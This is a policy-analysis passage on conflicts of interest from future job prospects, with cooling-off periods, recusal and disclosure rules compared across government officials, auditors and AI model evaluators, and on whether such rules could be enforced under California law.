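Declaring a conflict of interest doesn't remove the hope of a job, so governments also restrict which jobs officials can take after they leave, or what they can do in them. Officials care enough about these restrictions that some turn down pay rises to avoid them. There is some evidence that the restrictions make officials' decisions less favourable to industry, but it doesn't show that the decisions become more accurate. Most of the rules limit contact with a former agency but still let people take the job, which makes the evidence harder to apply to AI.

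### What the rules forbid

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, the conflict-of-interest law in the Druyun case, applies while an official is in office. According to a final rule in the Federal Register (2016), officials who are negotiating for a job must withdraw from any particular matter that they know will directly and predictably affect the prospective employer's finances. Government ethics standards extend this duty to officials who are looking for a job with that employer but haven't begun to negotiate.

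Under older federal *Ethics Guidance*, an official who sent a company an unsolicited résumé had to step aside from its matters, but could normally return after two months if the company didn't reply. An approach from a headhunter didn't trigger this duty unless the headhunter named the employer. Under a rule like this, the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic would probably have had to leave the assessment, but a colleague who planned to apply the following spring could have stayed.

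Section 207, reprinted in FLRA's *Selected Conflict of Interest Statutes*, applies to officials after they leave government. It bars them from contacting the government on a company's behalf to influence certain decisions, but it doesn't stop them from joining the company. The table lists it alongside the other main rules.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids or requires | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
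| Recusal (18 U.S.C. § 208) | Federal officials seeking a job | No work on matters that affect the possible employer | While the job search or talks last |
| Contact limits (18 U.S.C. § 207) | Former federal officials | No contact with government to influence it for someone else | Permanent for specific matters they worked on; one year for senior staff on any matter before their old agency |
| Bank examiners (12 U.S.C. § 1820(k)) | Senior examiners with lasting responsibility for one bank | No pay from that bank | One year after leaving |
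| Defence and other procurement (41 U.S.C. § 2104) | Officials with key roles in contracts above $10 million | No pay from the contractor | One year |
| Defence lobbying (2018 defence act) | Former generals, admirals and civilian equivalents | No lobbying of the Defense Department | One or two years, depending on rank |
| Sarbanes-Oxley (15 U.S.C. § 78j-1) | The audit firm | No audit of a client whose chief executive or finance chief was recently on its audit team | Audit work in the year before the new audit starts |
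| Look-back review (15 U.S.C. § 78o-7) | The rating agency | Must check whether a conflict influenced ratings of a departed analyst's new employer, and revise them if needed | Rating work in the previous year |
| UK Business Appointment Rules | Civil servants, special advisers and ministers | Must seek advice on new jobs, which can include a wait or other conditions | Usually up to two years after leaving |

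The rules for bank examiners and procurement officials come closest to banning the job itself, but both leave gaps. A procurement official can still join a division or affiliate of the contractor that makes different products. The examiners' rule covers consultants, but only those who work directly on the bank's affairs.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley rule, a company can hire its auditor's staff immediately, but it may then have to find another audit firm. The look-back review doesn't delay anyone's move to a new job either. It is the only rule in the table that requires someone to re-examine judgements made before the move, which are the ones that would be softened. But the rating agency reviews its own work and may not want to find a mistake.

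The UK mostly vets the jobs people take after leaving government rather than banning them. According to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*, the rules aim to stop people profiting from knowledge and contacts gained in government, and to prevent the appearance of wrongdoing. Until 13 October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments vetted the most senior cases. Thomas-Symonds (2025), the minister responsible, told Parliament that its work on former ministers would pass to the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards, Sir Laurie Magnus. The Civil Service Commission took over cases involving special advisers and civil servants from director general upwards.

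The Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025) explains that departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves. That would include applications from most testers at AISI, which is part of a government department. The Commission now also audits how departments treat staff in these lower grades. *Advising on exits* (2026) announced that the Commission was ready to begin reviewing the rules after running them for six months. Markson's *The end of Acoba* (2025) reports that the old committee's last chair thought the reorganisation did not go far enough and wanted simpler, stronger rules.

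### Officials who turned down pay rises

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found a way to detect whether officials wanted an outside job while they were still in government, whether or not they later left. The one-year contact ban in section 207 applies to most staff only if their basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Officials who might want to lobby their agency after leaving can therefore avoid the ban by keeping their pay just below the threshold.

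Kalmenovitz and colleagues obtained nearly 22 million yearly payroll records for 2004 to 2021. For each agency, they fitted a smooth curve to the salaries further from the threshold, which gave an estimate of how many people would have earned each salary if the threshold hadn't existed. They then looked for too many people just below it and too few just above. The share of officials who respond to the ban is

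1 − (actual number just above the threshold ÷ expected number just above it).

If the curve predicts 100 people in that range and the payroll contains 51, the share is 49%.

That was roughly the average in the 33 agencies, out of 166, where the clustering was statistically significant. These agencies include the SEC and several other financial regulators. Their officials would give up about $6,400 a year at most, or 7.4% of the average salary, to stay below the threshold.

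The 49% estimate from Kalmenovitz and colleagues covers employees whose pay would otherwise have been just above the threshold, so it does not support their conclusion that nearly half the staff of these agencies are actively considering private jobs. Of the employees they could follow individually in these agencies, only 4.3% were ever within $5,000 below the threshold. The estimate is also weak evidence about junior staff, and it excludes the 133 agencies with no detectable clustering.

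The clustering is hard to explain in any other way. The SEC's staff were exempt from the ban until April 2014, and they clustered below the threshold only once the exemption was ending. When Kalmenovitz and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed clustering. Employees who clustered below the real threshold received nearly 30% more promotions over their careers than colleagues with similar pay who never did, so they were not simply too weak to win promotion. They were also more likely to leave government, and those who left were more than twice as likely as average to become lobbyists.

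Congressional staff also avoided a restriction by staying below its salary threshold. A 2007 law strengthened a one-year ban on contacting former colleagues in Congress, but only for staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary ($130,500 from 2009). Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff then clustered below that threshold. Moving below it raised a staffer's chance of going straight into lobbying by about two percentage points. In an average year, only 1.5% of staff became lobbyists. One senior staffer recalled in an interview that a colleague had asked not to get a particular raise because it would trigger the ban.

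This also casts doubt on earlier evidence that the congressional ban worked. Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman found that, after 2007, staff above the line became less likely to lobby within a year than staff somewhat below it. Wirsching points out that the same gap would appear if future lobbyists had simply moved below the line.

### Effects on officials' decisions

Turning down a raise shows that an official values an outside job, not that the official's work is biased. Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked for bias in the SEC's enforcement cases. When the exemption ended in 2014, job prospects worsened for attorneys just above the threshold but not for those just below it. The researchers compared 609 enforcement attorneys within $5,000 of the threshold between 2010 and 2017. Before the change, the two groups brought similar numbers of cases. Afterwards, attorneys above the threshold brought relatively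 more, including more contested cases and more allegations of fraud.

The result supports the theory that job prospects encourage leniency. If attorneys had instead been tough to impress future employers, worse job prospects should have made them less tough. The result is in some tension with deHaan and colleagues' finding that SEC lawyers who later joined defence firms had been tougher.

A weakness of the comparison is that few attorneys remained above the threshold after 2014, when the share of the sample below it rose from 64% to 94%. Those who remained above it may never have wanted to leave and may have been more committed to enforcement all along. The reported percentages also imply that only about 60 of the study's 1,502 yearly observations were of attorneys above the threshold after the change, so a handful of unusually active people could account for much of the difference.

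The link to rulemaking is even weaker. Agencies with clustering had about 15% fewer paperwork regulations than other agencies, or roughly nine fewer each, and their regulations took companies less time to comply with. But these agencies also regulate different industries and are more independent, and either difference could explain the gap. Having fewer paperwork regulations also doesn't necessarily mean an agency is lenient.

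*Search Frictions and Product Design in the Municipal Bond Market* (Brancaccio and Kang, 2025) provides better evidence on a restriction that delays the job itself. Local governments often negotiate a bond's design with its underwriter, which also trades the bond later. The paper shows that underwriters profit from complicated bonds because other traders find them harder to sell. Some states make officials wait before they can join firms connected with their government work. Adopting such rules reduced unusual bond provisions, such as floating interest rates, by an average of 6%.

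The official is negotiating with a possible future employer, so the study is useful evidence that a restriction can change decisions while people are still in their jobs. But the simpler bonds weren't clearly better for the public, because Brancaccio and Kang also found that unusual provisions gave governments flexibility in repaying their debts and reduced the risk of default.

*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) studied employment restrictions on the commissioners who regulate electricity prices in US states. States adopted the restrictions in different years, so the study compared prices in states with and without them from 1960 to 1996. Industrial prices were about 5%, 7%, 6% and 9% lower in the first four years after a law passed, and the difference was no longer statistically significant from the fifth year. Household and commercial prices didn't change significantly.

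Those figures may overstate even the temporary effect. Industrial prices in the same states were already an estimated 3% to 4% lower during the five years before the laws, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. Measured from the year before a law passed, the largest fall was about 5%.

Law and Long suggest two reasons why the effect faded. Regulators eventually have to let utilities pass on rising costs, and utilities may have found other ways to influence regulators, such as campaign contributions. Large industrial customers may also have gained influence, since the laws probably didn't stop them from hiring former regulators. That last possibility would matter in AI too, because an evaluator barred from working at one company might start considering jobs at its rivals.

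### The one-year rule for auditors

Research on the Sarbanes-Oxley rule mostly tests the assumptions behind it. *Auditor's Move to Client Company Can Erode Independence* (Iacone, 2018) describes a Simon Fraser University study in which auditors were more likely to side with a client's finance chief who came from their own firm, even after two years. This casts doubt on the assumption that a year apart is long enough for auditors to treat a former colleague like any other client. The finding concerns loyalty to a former colleague, so it can't show how long someone's own hope of a job would influence them.

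Investors seem to have liked the hires that the rule now discourages. A summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011) covers 3,176 accounting and finance officers hired between 1985 and July 2002, of whom 193 came directly from the company's own audit firm. Share prices rose an average of 1.2% more than expected after those 193 appointments, compared with 0.2% for the whole sample. The new officers may have been valuable because they already knew the company's systems. But shareholders might also welcome an easier audit, so the gain doesn't prove that the rule causes companies to be run less well.

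Some critics argue that the rule makes accounts less reliable by excluding the candidates who know a company best. *An examination of perceptions of auditor independence and financial reporting quality* also raises this possibility. A 2008 Cato Institute article proposes disclosure and company safeguards instead.

Audit partners in Australia must periodically stop working on a client and wait before they return. Mattocks, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that longer waits were associated with better audits after the partner returned, but worse audits during the wait. None of these partners had gone to work for the client, so the study mainly shows that keeping an experienced person away can make audits worse during the absence.

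### Recruitment, expertise and evasion

The best measurements of how restrictions hurt recruitment come from politics. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) studied US state legislatures between 1968 and 2022, as states adopted restrictions at different times. The laws reduced the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year from 6.1% to about 2.2%. But the number of new candidates also fell by about 15%, and the chance that a candidate faced no opponent rose by 9.4 percentage points from a baseline of 31%. Moderate and independent candidates were the most likely to be put off. The evidence on candidates' education was mixed.

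Restrictions don't always deter the most able people. *Jumping without Parachutes* (Gamalerio and Trombetta, 2025) found that restrictions on Italian politicians discouraged less-educated candidates most. Fisman and colleagues suggest that the affected jobs in Italy's state-owned firms and bureaucracy appealed to politicians with few other options, whereas American lobbying firms want people with skills and connections. AI companies also want skilled people, so evaluators seem more likely to follow the American pattern, though standing for election is very different from applying for a technical job.

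In *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners*, Law and Long (2011) found signs of lost experience among utility commissioners in states with employment restrictions. Where the law forbade former commissioners to work on their previous cases, they had served about three years less (the average term was 6.6 years) and were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. Commissioners in states with restrictions also had less expertise. The sample was only 97 people, and states with such laws may differ in other ways.

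Fisman and colleagues found the opposite effect on length of service, with legislators more likely to seek re-election after a restriction passed. The design of the rules may explain the difference. A fixed waiting period makes leaving less attractive, whereas a ban on working on previous cases expands with every case handled, which gives people a reason to leave early. An evaluator barred from joining each company they tested would have the same reason to leave early.

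Losing people who move between sectors could also weaken oversight directly. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior regulators who had moved between sectors managed more complex regulations than their colleagues. But nobody has shown that a restriction would remove these people, or that their replacements would do worse.

The claim that employment restrictions make it harder for government to recruit technical staff rests mostly on argument rather than data. The law lets the Office of Government Ethics exempt posts from the one-year contact ban if the ban would make hiring qualified people unduly hard, and the SEC had such an exemption for about ten years. The SEC then asked to give up the exemption, presumably because it thought it could recruit without one.

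Researchers have measured manipulation of pay better than any other form of evasion. Wirsching also cites research on "shadow lobbying", in which former officials influence policy without registering as lobbyists. Section 207 allows something similar, since a former SEC attorney can't contact the agency during the one-year ban but can tell a colleague at the new firm what to write. It is unclear how many people use consultancies, affiliates or advisory titles to get round a ban on taking a job. The gaps in the procurement and bank examiners' rules show that this is possible, which is a reason to write definitions carefully, but they don't show how much harm it causes.

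### How long, and for whom

The evidence doesn't establish a best length for a cooling-off period. American rules often use one year, and the nearest thing to a comparison with two years is a simulation by Kalmenovitz and colleagues. In their model, extending the contact ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of labour to government by 0.13%, while abolishing the ban would raise leniency by 1.7%. These effects are small partly because officials in the model can avoid the ban by staying below the pay threshold, so the simulation doesn't show that a longer ban without that loophole would have little effect.

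The simulated figures also depend heavily on assumptions. *Closing the Revolving Door*, Drexel LeBow's summary of another draft, puts the effect of abolishing all restrictions at almost 3%. But the estimates of how many officials respond and what they give up seem stable, since *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) cites the same 49% and 7.4% from the 2025 version.

Another of the model's results looks like a strong case for better monitoring. When Kalmenovitz and colleagues doubled the cost of leniency to an official, leniency fell by half. But this follows almost directly from how they set up the model. Roughly, an official chooses the amount of leniency, *l*, that maximises

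b*l* − ½γ*l*²,

where b is the career benefit of leniency and γ reflects the risk of getting caught. The best choice is *l* = b/γ, so doubling γ always halves *l*. Monitoring may well work better than a longer ban, but this calculation can't show that it does.

Fisman and colleagues' data don't establish whether a restriction still has an effect after it expires. Registrations within two years of leaving office fell by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points within one year, so fewer people became lobbyists in the second year as well. But some of the laws last for two years, and the combined figures can't separate them from the shorter ones. A delay also does little to reduce the incentive if the job is still available afterward, as the earlier worked example illustrated.

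There is a better case for carefully choosing which people and jobs to restrict. A pay threshold encourages manipulation, so a rule should instead depend on whether someone assessed the company. It should also cover paid consulting and work for the company's affiliates. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* argues that restrictions should vary with the agency people leave and the role they take. The evidence on auditors also suggests the new role matters.

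Contact bans seem poorly suited to the conflict of interest created by possible future jobs at AI companies. Lobbying firms hire former officials largely for their contacts, so a one-year contact ban makes an official less useful to a firm and reduces what the official can gain by pleasing it. But an AI company that wants an evaluator to do research would lose almost nothing if that person couldn't contact METR or AISI for a year. A temporary ban on taking the job, like the rule for bank examiners, would affect the incentive more directly, and Brancaccio and Kang's study offers some support for this approach.

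There are many banks, however, so an examiner who can't join one for a year can still apply to others. If AI evaluators were barred for a year from joining any company whose models they had tested, an experienced evaluator could be barred from nearly all the leading developers at once. None of these studies shows how many skilled people would still become evaluators under those terms.

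## Rules proposed and adopted for AI evaluators

Current rules for AI evaluators require independence in general terms but barely address future jobs. Researchers have suggested cooling-off periods, but no AI evaluator is publicly known to have adopted one. In California, where METR, OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, courts would probably not enforce a cooling-off period based only on an employment contract.

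### What evaluators have adopted

METR summarises its conflict-of-interest policy in one sentence, which commits it to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose any that remain in its reports. The summary doesn't list kinds of conflict, so it covers job talks only by implication. METR evidently treats them as a conflict, since it disclosed the talks between Anthropic and one of its evaluators in October 2026. This general commitment lets METR choose a sensible response to each case, but readers can't tell from it which conflicts METR would think too serious to handle by disclosure.

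Apollo Research takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Of its four published rules, the one on recusal for financial interests comes closest to covering future jobs. A signed job offer that includes shares would surely count as a financial interest. A friendly message from a recruiter probably wouldn't, although the prospect of a job could be worth far more to the evaluator than a small shareholding. The rules don't define which job prospects count.

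The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets terms for outside evaluations. METR helped develop it, according to METR's *Careers* page, and was one of the first to use it, along with Transluce and SecureBio. METR applied the standard in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access to private information and more editorial independence than evaluators had previously had.

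The standard's checklist covers current employment but not job talks, as METR's answer of "No" in October showed. The Forum could cover these talks by adding a question, such as whether anyone on the team has discussed a job with the developer in the past year. This would identify evaluators who had talks or offers, but not those waiting for the report to come out before applying.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published conditions for embedded assessments in an open letter, which is not binding. The condition on rewards for particular findings covers organisations but not individual evaluators. Even if it covered individuals, it might not reach an unspoken bargain over a future job, because nobody promises a reward.

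The letter also asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and gives lawsuits and loss of funding as examples. Refusing to hire a critic could be retaliation too. An evaluator who expected it would have the same reason to soften a report as one who hoped for a reward. Such retaliation would be very hard to prove, because companies turn down most applicants and rarely have to explain why.

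### What the law requires so far

In the European Union, the AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Charnock and colleagues quote the Code's requirement that signatories use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". Each company must find evaluators who are independent of it, but the Code excuses a company that searched early and couldn't find any. A stricter definition of independence could therefore lead to fewer outside evaluations if it ruled out most of the people able to do them.

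The European Commission can also evaluate models itself, through its AI Office. Article 92 of the Act lets it appoint experts for this, who must be independent of any AI provider. Experts on the Commission's scientific panel must also publish a declaration of their interests, and the AI Office must set up procedures for managing conflicts. This is sounder than letting a company choose its own evaluator, because the Commission has no stake in a favorable result. But independence from a provider most naturally means having no current tie to it. Whether it also excludes an expert who has applied for a job there will depend on the AI Office's procedures and on what experts choose to declare.

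Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, goes further than the European Code. From 2028, a large frontier developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of its compliance. This wording doesn't settle whether an auditor who hopes to join the developer is independent. Because the duty falls on the developer, a company that recruited its auditor partway through an audit might itself be in breach. That would be a useful deterrent if the state's enforcers decided that such recruitment compromised the auditor's independence, but their position won't be known until they have to decide a case.

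Other states are setting up independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues describe the main laws. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require developers to use one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has launched a pilot with up to five IVOs, while Virginia has only asked a commission to study the idea.

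Congress has not passed an equivalent. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as a proposal in November. A separate discussion draft from June would give most of the licensing to CAISI. Twice-yearly assessments would need more evaluators than yearly ones. They would also make a one-year cooling-off period more burdensome for evaluators, because anyone who took part in every round would always be within six months of their last assessment and so could never join the company without waiting.

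A body that licenses AI evaluators can require every applicant to have a written rule on job talks with AI companies, and it can check the records later. If evaluators set their own policies instead, one that adopts a strict rule may lose staff to one that doesn't.

### Proposals for cooling-off periods and rotation

Brundage and colleagues make the firmest proposal, arguing that auditors' independence requires mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit work. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR or Apollo, though contributors didn't necessarily agree with every proposal. Neither METR's summary of its policy nor Apollo's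 published rules include a cooling-off period.

A waiting period before evaluators can join an AI company is meant to address the hope of a job there. Requiring company employees to wait before joining an evaluator addresses old loyalties and shareholdings, and would have delayed people such as Tom Cunningham, who moved from OpenAI to METR. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some expertise could subcontract or form consortia. This might soften the effect of a waiting period for former company employees, because a recent OpenAI employee could work as a subcontractor and explain how a monitoring system works while others decided whether it was good enough.

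Charnock and colleagues treat cooling-off more cautiously, as one of several options. Under their version, evaluators would wait before joining a developer they had assessed or one of its competitors. Another option is to rotate evaluators between successive reviews, which would reduce familiarity but require new people to learn each company's systems from scratch. Where there are too few people to rotate, staff of the evaluation organisation who aren't embedded could periodically review the findings. In their final recommendations, Charnock and colleagues ask only for evaluators to disclose and manage conflicts of interest and for limits on commercial ties and payments, leaving out both cooling-off and rotation.

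Charnock and colleagues give a second reason for cooling-off periods, which is to protect the developer's secrets. An embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models, and that knowledge would be less valuable if the evaluator had to wait before joining a competitor. They suggest that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could be less of a risk to those secrets than the company's own employees, who may be free to go straight to a competitor.

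A company negotiating an assessment has an obvious reason to bar evaluators from taking jobs at its competitors, but much less reason to bar them from taking jobs at the company itself. A contract that barred them only from competitors would make the conflict of interest worse. Suppose an evaluator could hope for a job at any of four companies, including the one she is assessing. Under such a contract, only that company could hire her immediately, so its opinion of her would matter more than before. An organisation that accepts a ban on joining competitors should therefore insist that the ban also cover the assessed company.

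Rotation and cooling-off rules would also have to work with continuous assessments, which Charnock and colleagues recommend. METR's first embedded assessment lasted three weeks, so a one-year wait would have had a clear starting date. In a continuous assessment, the wait might not start until the evaluator leaves the team, possibly years after she made a judgement that someone later questions. A fixed term inside one company, such as nine months, would at least limit how long an evaluator worked among possible future colleagues.

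Kalkar and colleagues are more concerned with institutions than with individual careers. They describe securing evaluators' independence as a foundational problem, and they worry that treating IVOs as "embedded" assessors inside frontier companies makes capture more likely. They want a separate body to decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and to keep checking that they still do. They also argue that IVOs should examine AI in hospitals, banks and other organisations that use it, as well as the models of frontier companies. Although they don't give this as a reason, broader work could also reduce the conflict of interest created by future jobs, because evaluators whose skills were in demand at many businesses that use AI would depend less on the goodwill of Anthropic or OpenAI.

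### A job approach three weeks into an assessment

Suppose a non-profit has six evaluators inside an AI company for six weeks. One of them leads the tests of whether the company's models can break out of their restricted environments. At the end of the third week, a research manager at the company asks her over lunch whether she would ever think of joining. She says she is flattered and would like to talk once the assessment is over.

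The table shows what each set of rules would require next. The first six rows cover existing rules or conditions, except for the Forum's letter, which is only a request. The last three rows are proposals.

| Text | The evaluator | Her employer | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's policy, as summarised | No specific duty | Mitigate the conflict if possible; disclose it in the report if not | No duty |
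| Apollo Research's published rules | Step aside if Apollo considers the approach a financial interest | Decide whether it is one | No duty |
| AEF-1 checklist's employment question | No duty, because she doesn't yet work for the company | Answer "No" | No duty |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | No specific duty | Disclose and mitigate the conflict | Rely on evaluators who do so; don't retaliate over findings |
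| EU Code of Practice | No direct duty | Be independent and qualified | Make sure that its outside evaluators are independent |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | No direct duty | Be independent | Retain an independent auditor each year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Would depend on the licensing terms | Hold a federal licence | Undergo an assessment every six months |
| Brundage and colleagues | Wait before joining the company | Disclose financial relationships | Accept standard terms |
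| Charnock and colleagues | Disclose the conflict; possibly wait before joining the company or a competitor | Manage the conflict; possibly rotate staff or have outside colleagues review the work | Agree to the terms before the assessment starts |

The clearest gap is in the last column. Although the company started the conversation, none of these texts clearly forbids its staff from approaching an evaluator during an assessment or requires them to report it. The evaluator's employer may therefore learn of the lunch only if she mentions it.

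Existing government ethics rules are clearer. If she worked for CAISI, she would have to withdraw from the assessment because she left open the possibility of a job. She could have continued if she had turned the manager down at once. A non-profit could put the same distinction in its staff handbook without waiting for a new law.

An evaluator who turns down a company's approach about a job still has some conflict of interest, since she knows the company is interested in her. But it is reasonable to let her stay on the assessment, because otherwise a company could remove a troublesome evaluator just by approaching her. Even with this rule, it could remove anyone who was tempted to accept. In METR's first assessment at Anthropic, which one employee carried out alone, a single approach could have stopped the work.

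A duty on the company would deal with this better. The assessment agreement could forbid the company's staff to discuss jobs with the evaluators until some time after the report came out, and require the company to tell the evaluators' employer about any approach. The rule would need to define what counts as discussing a job, because evaluators and company staff talk constantly, often informally. According to METR, the collaboration that led to its first embedded assessment began with an approach from an Anthropic employee. A manager who tells an evaluator "you should do more of this kind of work" may or may not be testing their interest in a job.

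Removing her protects only the second three weeks of work, so her employer also has to decide what to do about the first three. She may have hoped for a job before anyone mentioned one, and she has already decided how hard to push on several tests. A colleague could repeat the tests that depended most on her judgement, particularly those in which the model failed and she stopped trying. Repeating every test would take another three weeks, but repeating the five most important might take a few days.

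The colleague will need access to the evaluator's notes, but to protect secrets, companies may forbid evaluators to take copies off the premises. Charnock and colleagues list this among the security measures an agreement could include. An agreement that relies on outside review therefore has to give at least one person who isn't embedded a way to read the notes, perhaps in a secure room at the company.

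Finally, besides saying that a conflict existed, the report should give the date of the approach, the part of the assessment she had led, the date she stepped aside and which of her tests a colleague repeated. The experiments on disclosure suggest that readers might not know how to correct for the conflict, but these details would show them whether anyone had checked the work.

### Would stricter rules leave too few evaluators?

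Charnock and colleagues make the main objection to tougher rules, which is that few people have the skills to assess a frontier AI company, and many of those who do have worked for one or might want to. They think excluding everyone with earlier connections to a frontier developer would be impractical and undesirable, and they warn that cooling-off periods could make recruitment harder.

The objection is much stronger against restrictions on who can become an evaluator than against restrictions on where evaluators can go next. Suppose an organisation hires ten people a year, three of them straight from AI companies. It would have to do without those three for a year if there were a one-year wait on entry, whereas a one-year wait on exit would lose it only the applicants whom the wait put off. Restrictions on US state legislators reduced the number of new candidates by about 15%. With a similar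 drop in applicants, the organisation might still fill all ten posts, though perhaps with weaker people. An exit rule might also persuade some existing staff to stay longer. Nobody has measured either effect among AI evaluators, and people who can already choose between several well-paid jobs may be easier to put off than politicians.

Recusal loses far fewer people than a ban. An evaluator in job talks with OpenAI can go on assessing Google DeepMind, unless Google is also a possible employer, and she can take the OpenAI job whenever she likes. Her recusal causes some disruption to one project. But recusal works only when the conflict is known and someone else in the organisation can take over. Kalkar and colleagues expect some IVOs to be small businesses or even one-person consultancies. A consultant working alone who has a conflict would have to hand the whole assessment to another organisation.

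Another reply is to pay people while they wait. At METR's advertised salaries, a year's pay might be about $400,000. If four people a year left for AI companies, paying each of them to spend a year on unrelated work would cost $1.6 million. METR's donations would easily cover that, and METR would still get some useful research from the people it paid. A government institute would pay less per person but would have more trouble justifying the expense. Evaluators would still miss out on the company shares they could have been earning, so some would see the wait as a large loss. The hiring company shouldn't pay them directly, since they would then effectively be on its payroll.

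Higher pay for all evaluators would help recruitment and reduce the incentive to soften findings. A rise of $100,000 for each of METR's 35 staff would cost $3.5 million a year, roughly twice as much as paying four leavers to wait. In the earlier worked example, a rise of that size reduced that incentive far more than a one-year wait that only postponed the job, but no more than a wait that also cost the evaluator a year of the new job's higher salary. In the second case, the wait would be cheaper than the rise. Higher pay also influences people who hope to leave but never do.

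Duties on the hiring company don't reduce the number of evaluators unless they prevent job offers that would have attracted people to the field. They are also easier to enforce, because there are only a few frontier companies and each has lawyers and records. A company could promise not to recruit during an assessment, keep the people who deal with evaluators out of decisions to hire them, and publish the names or number of evaluators it has recently hired. Publishing this information could lead later evaluators to believe that leniency will help them get hired. But people in such a small field mostly know already who has gone where, so outsiders would learn more from a public list than evaluators would.

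A look-back review of leavers' work, like the one US law requires of rating agencies, would also let people take the jobs they want. Each review might take two people two weeks, so an organisation that loses four people a year would spend 16 person-weeks on reviews, about a third of one person's annual work. The main benefit would be making exposure more likely, since even a small chance of exposure cancelled the gain from softening in the worked example.

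The reviewer would have to be able to disagree with the original evaluation, which is hard for an organisation reviewing its own work. Another evaluator would be more independent, unless its staff hoped to work for the same company. In that case, a licensing body would be a better choice. Someone would also have to keep the original notes, the test logs and ideally the same version of the model for the review, and companies hold most of these.

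### Enforcing a cooling-off period in California

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. A cooling-off clause in a METR employee's contract would be such a restraint.

The leading case is *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm, had made Raymond Edwards, a tax manager in Los Angeles, agree that for 18 months after leaving he would not do similar work for clients he had recently served. The California Supreme Court struck down this term and refused to make an exception for narrow restraints. A clause barring an evaluator from joining Anthropic for a year after assessing it would look very similar. METR could argue that the clause protected public trust rather than its own business, but section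 16600 contains no exception for good motives.

The law has since become stricter. Since 2024, California has barred employers from even including such terms in employees' contracts, and it treats them as unenforceable wherever the employee signed. An evaluator couldn't avoid the problem by choosing another state's law. Apollo started in London and opened a San Francisco office in 2026. The same clause in its contracts might have some chance in an English court, which can uphold a reasonable restraint, but almost none in a Californian one.

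This also weakens the argument that evaluators would be less likely than employees to take secrets to competitors. AI staff in California can move freely between companies largely because section 16600 voids contract terms that would stop them, and it would void the same terms in an evaluator's contract. Developers can still rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law, which restrict what people disclose but not where they work.

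Paying evaluators to wait may not solve the legal problem. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the California Supreme Court held that a company could not end a former employee's pension for going to work for a competitor. Courts might object in the same way to a payment that evaluators would lose if they joined an AI company. It would be safer to keep evaluators employed for the year, on other work at full pay. Employees owe their employer some loyalty while employed, but they can normally resign at any time, so this arrangement would delay only those willing to wait.

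Recusal and disclosure rules are much safer legally. A rule that an evaluator must report being approached about a job and leave the project changes her assignment but doesn't restrict where she can work next. An evaluation organization in California can therefore adopt most of what the worked case called for without conflicting with section 16600.

A company's promise not to hire evaluators is less certain to be enforceable. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a consulting firm's contract barred its client from hiring any of the firm's staff for a year. The client hired someone who had never worked on its project, and a California appeal court refused to enforce the clause. The court did not decide whether a narrower clause, limited to people who had worked for the client, could be valid. An assessment agreement that covered only the six people on the team, for a short period, would therefore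 be more likely to be enforced than one that covered everyone at METR. A promise merely not to approach them during the assessment would have an even better chance, since they could still apply for jobs themselves.

AI companies should be careful about agreeing with each other on a waiting period before hiring evaluators. US antitrust authorities treat a standalone agreement between competing employers not to hire certain people as illegal, and AI companies and evaluators compete for the same researchers. The same concern applies to a common waiting period agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has published its member companies' approaches to third-party assessments. A restriction that forms part of a genuine assessment contract is easier to defend than a general agreement between companies.

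A statute would avoid the problem with section 16600, which voids contracts but not other laws. California already restricts lobbying by some of its former officials by statute, and it could likewise bar evaluators from joining a company for a year after auditing it under state law. Congress could do so nationally and override any conflicting state law. Legislators would still have to decide whether the bar covered whole teams or only their leaders, and whether it applied to voluntary assessments as well as required ones. They would also have to consider whether the bar would leave enough auditors to carry out the required audits.

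Illinois might struggle to restrict where an evaluator in Berkeley can work, but it can decide which audits satisfy its own law. It could require that the audit firm have a recusal rule and that nobody on the team have discussed a job with the developer. The developer would then have to find an auditor who met these conditions, and evaluators wouldn't have to promise not to work for any company. A private standard such as AEF-1 could contain similar conditions, but if it also discouraged companies from hiring former evaluators, a court might treat that part as a restraint of trade. Other governments could adopt the same conditions. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) already offers guidance to third-party evaluators on behalf of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

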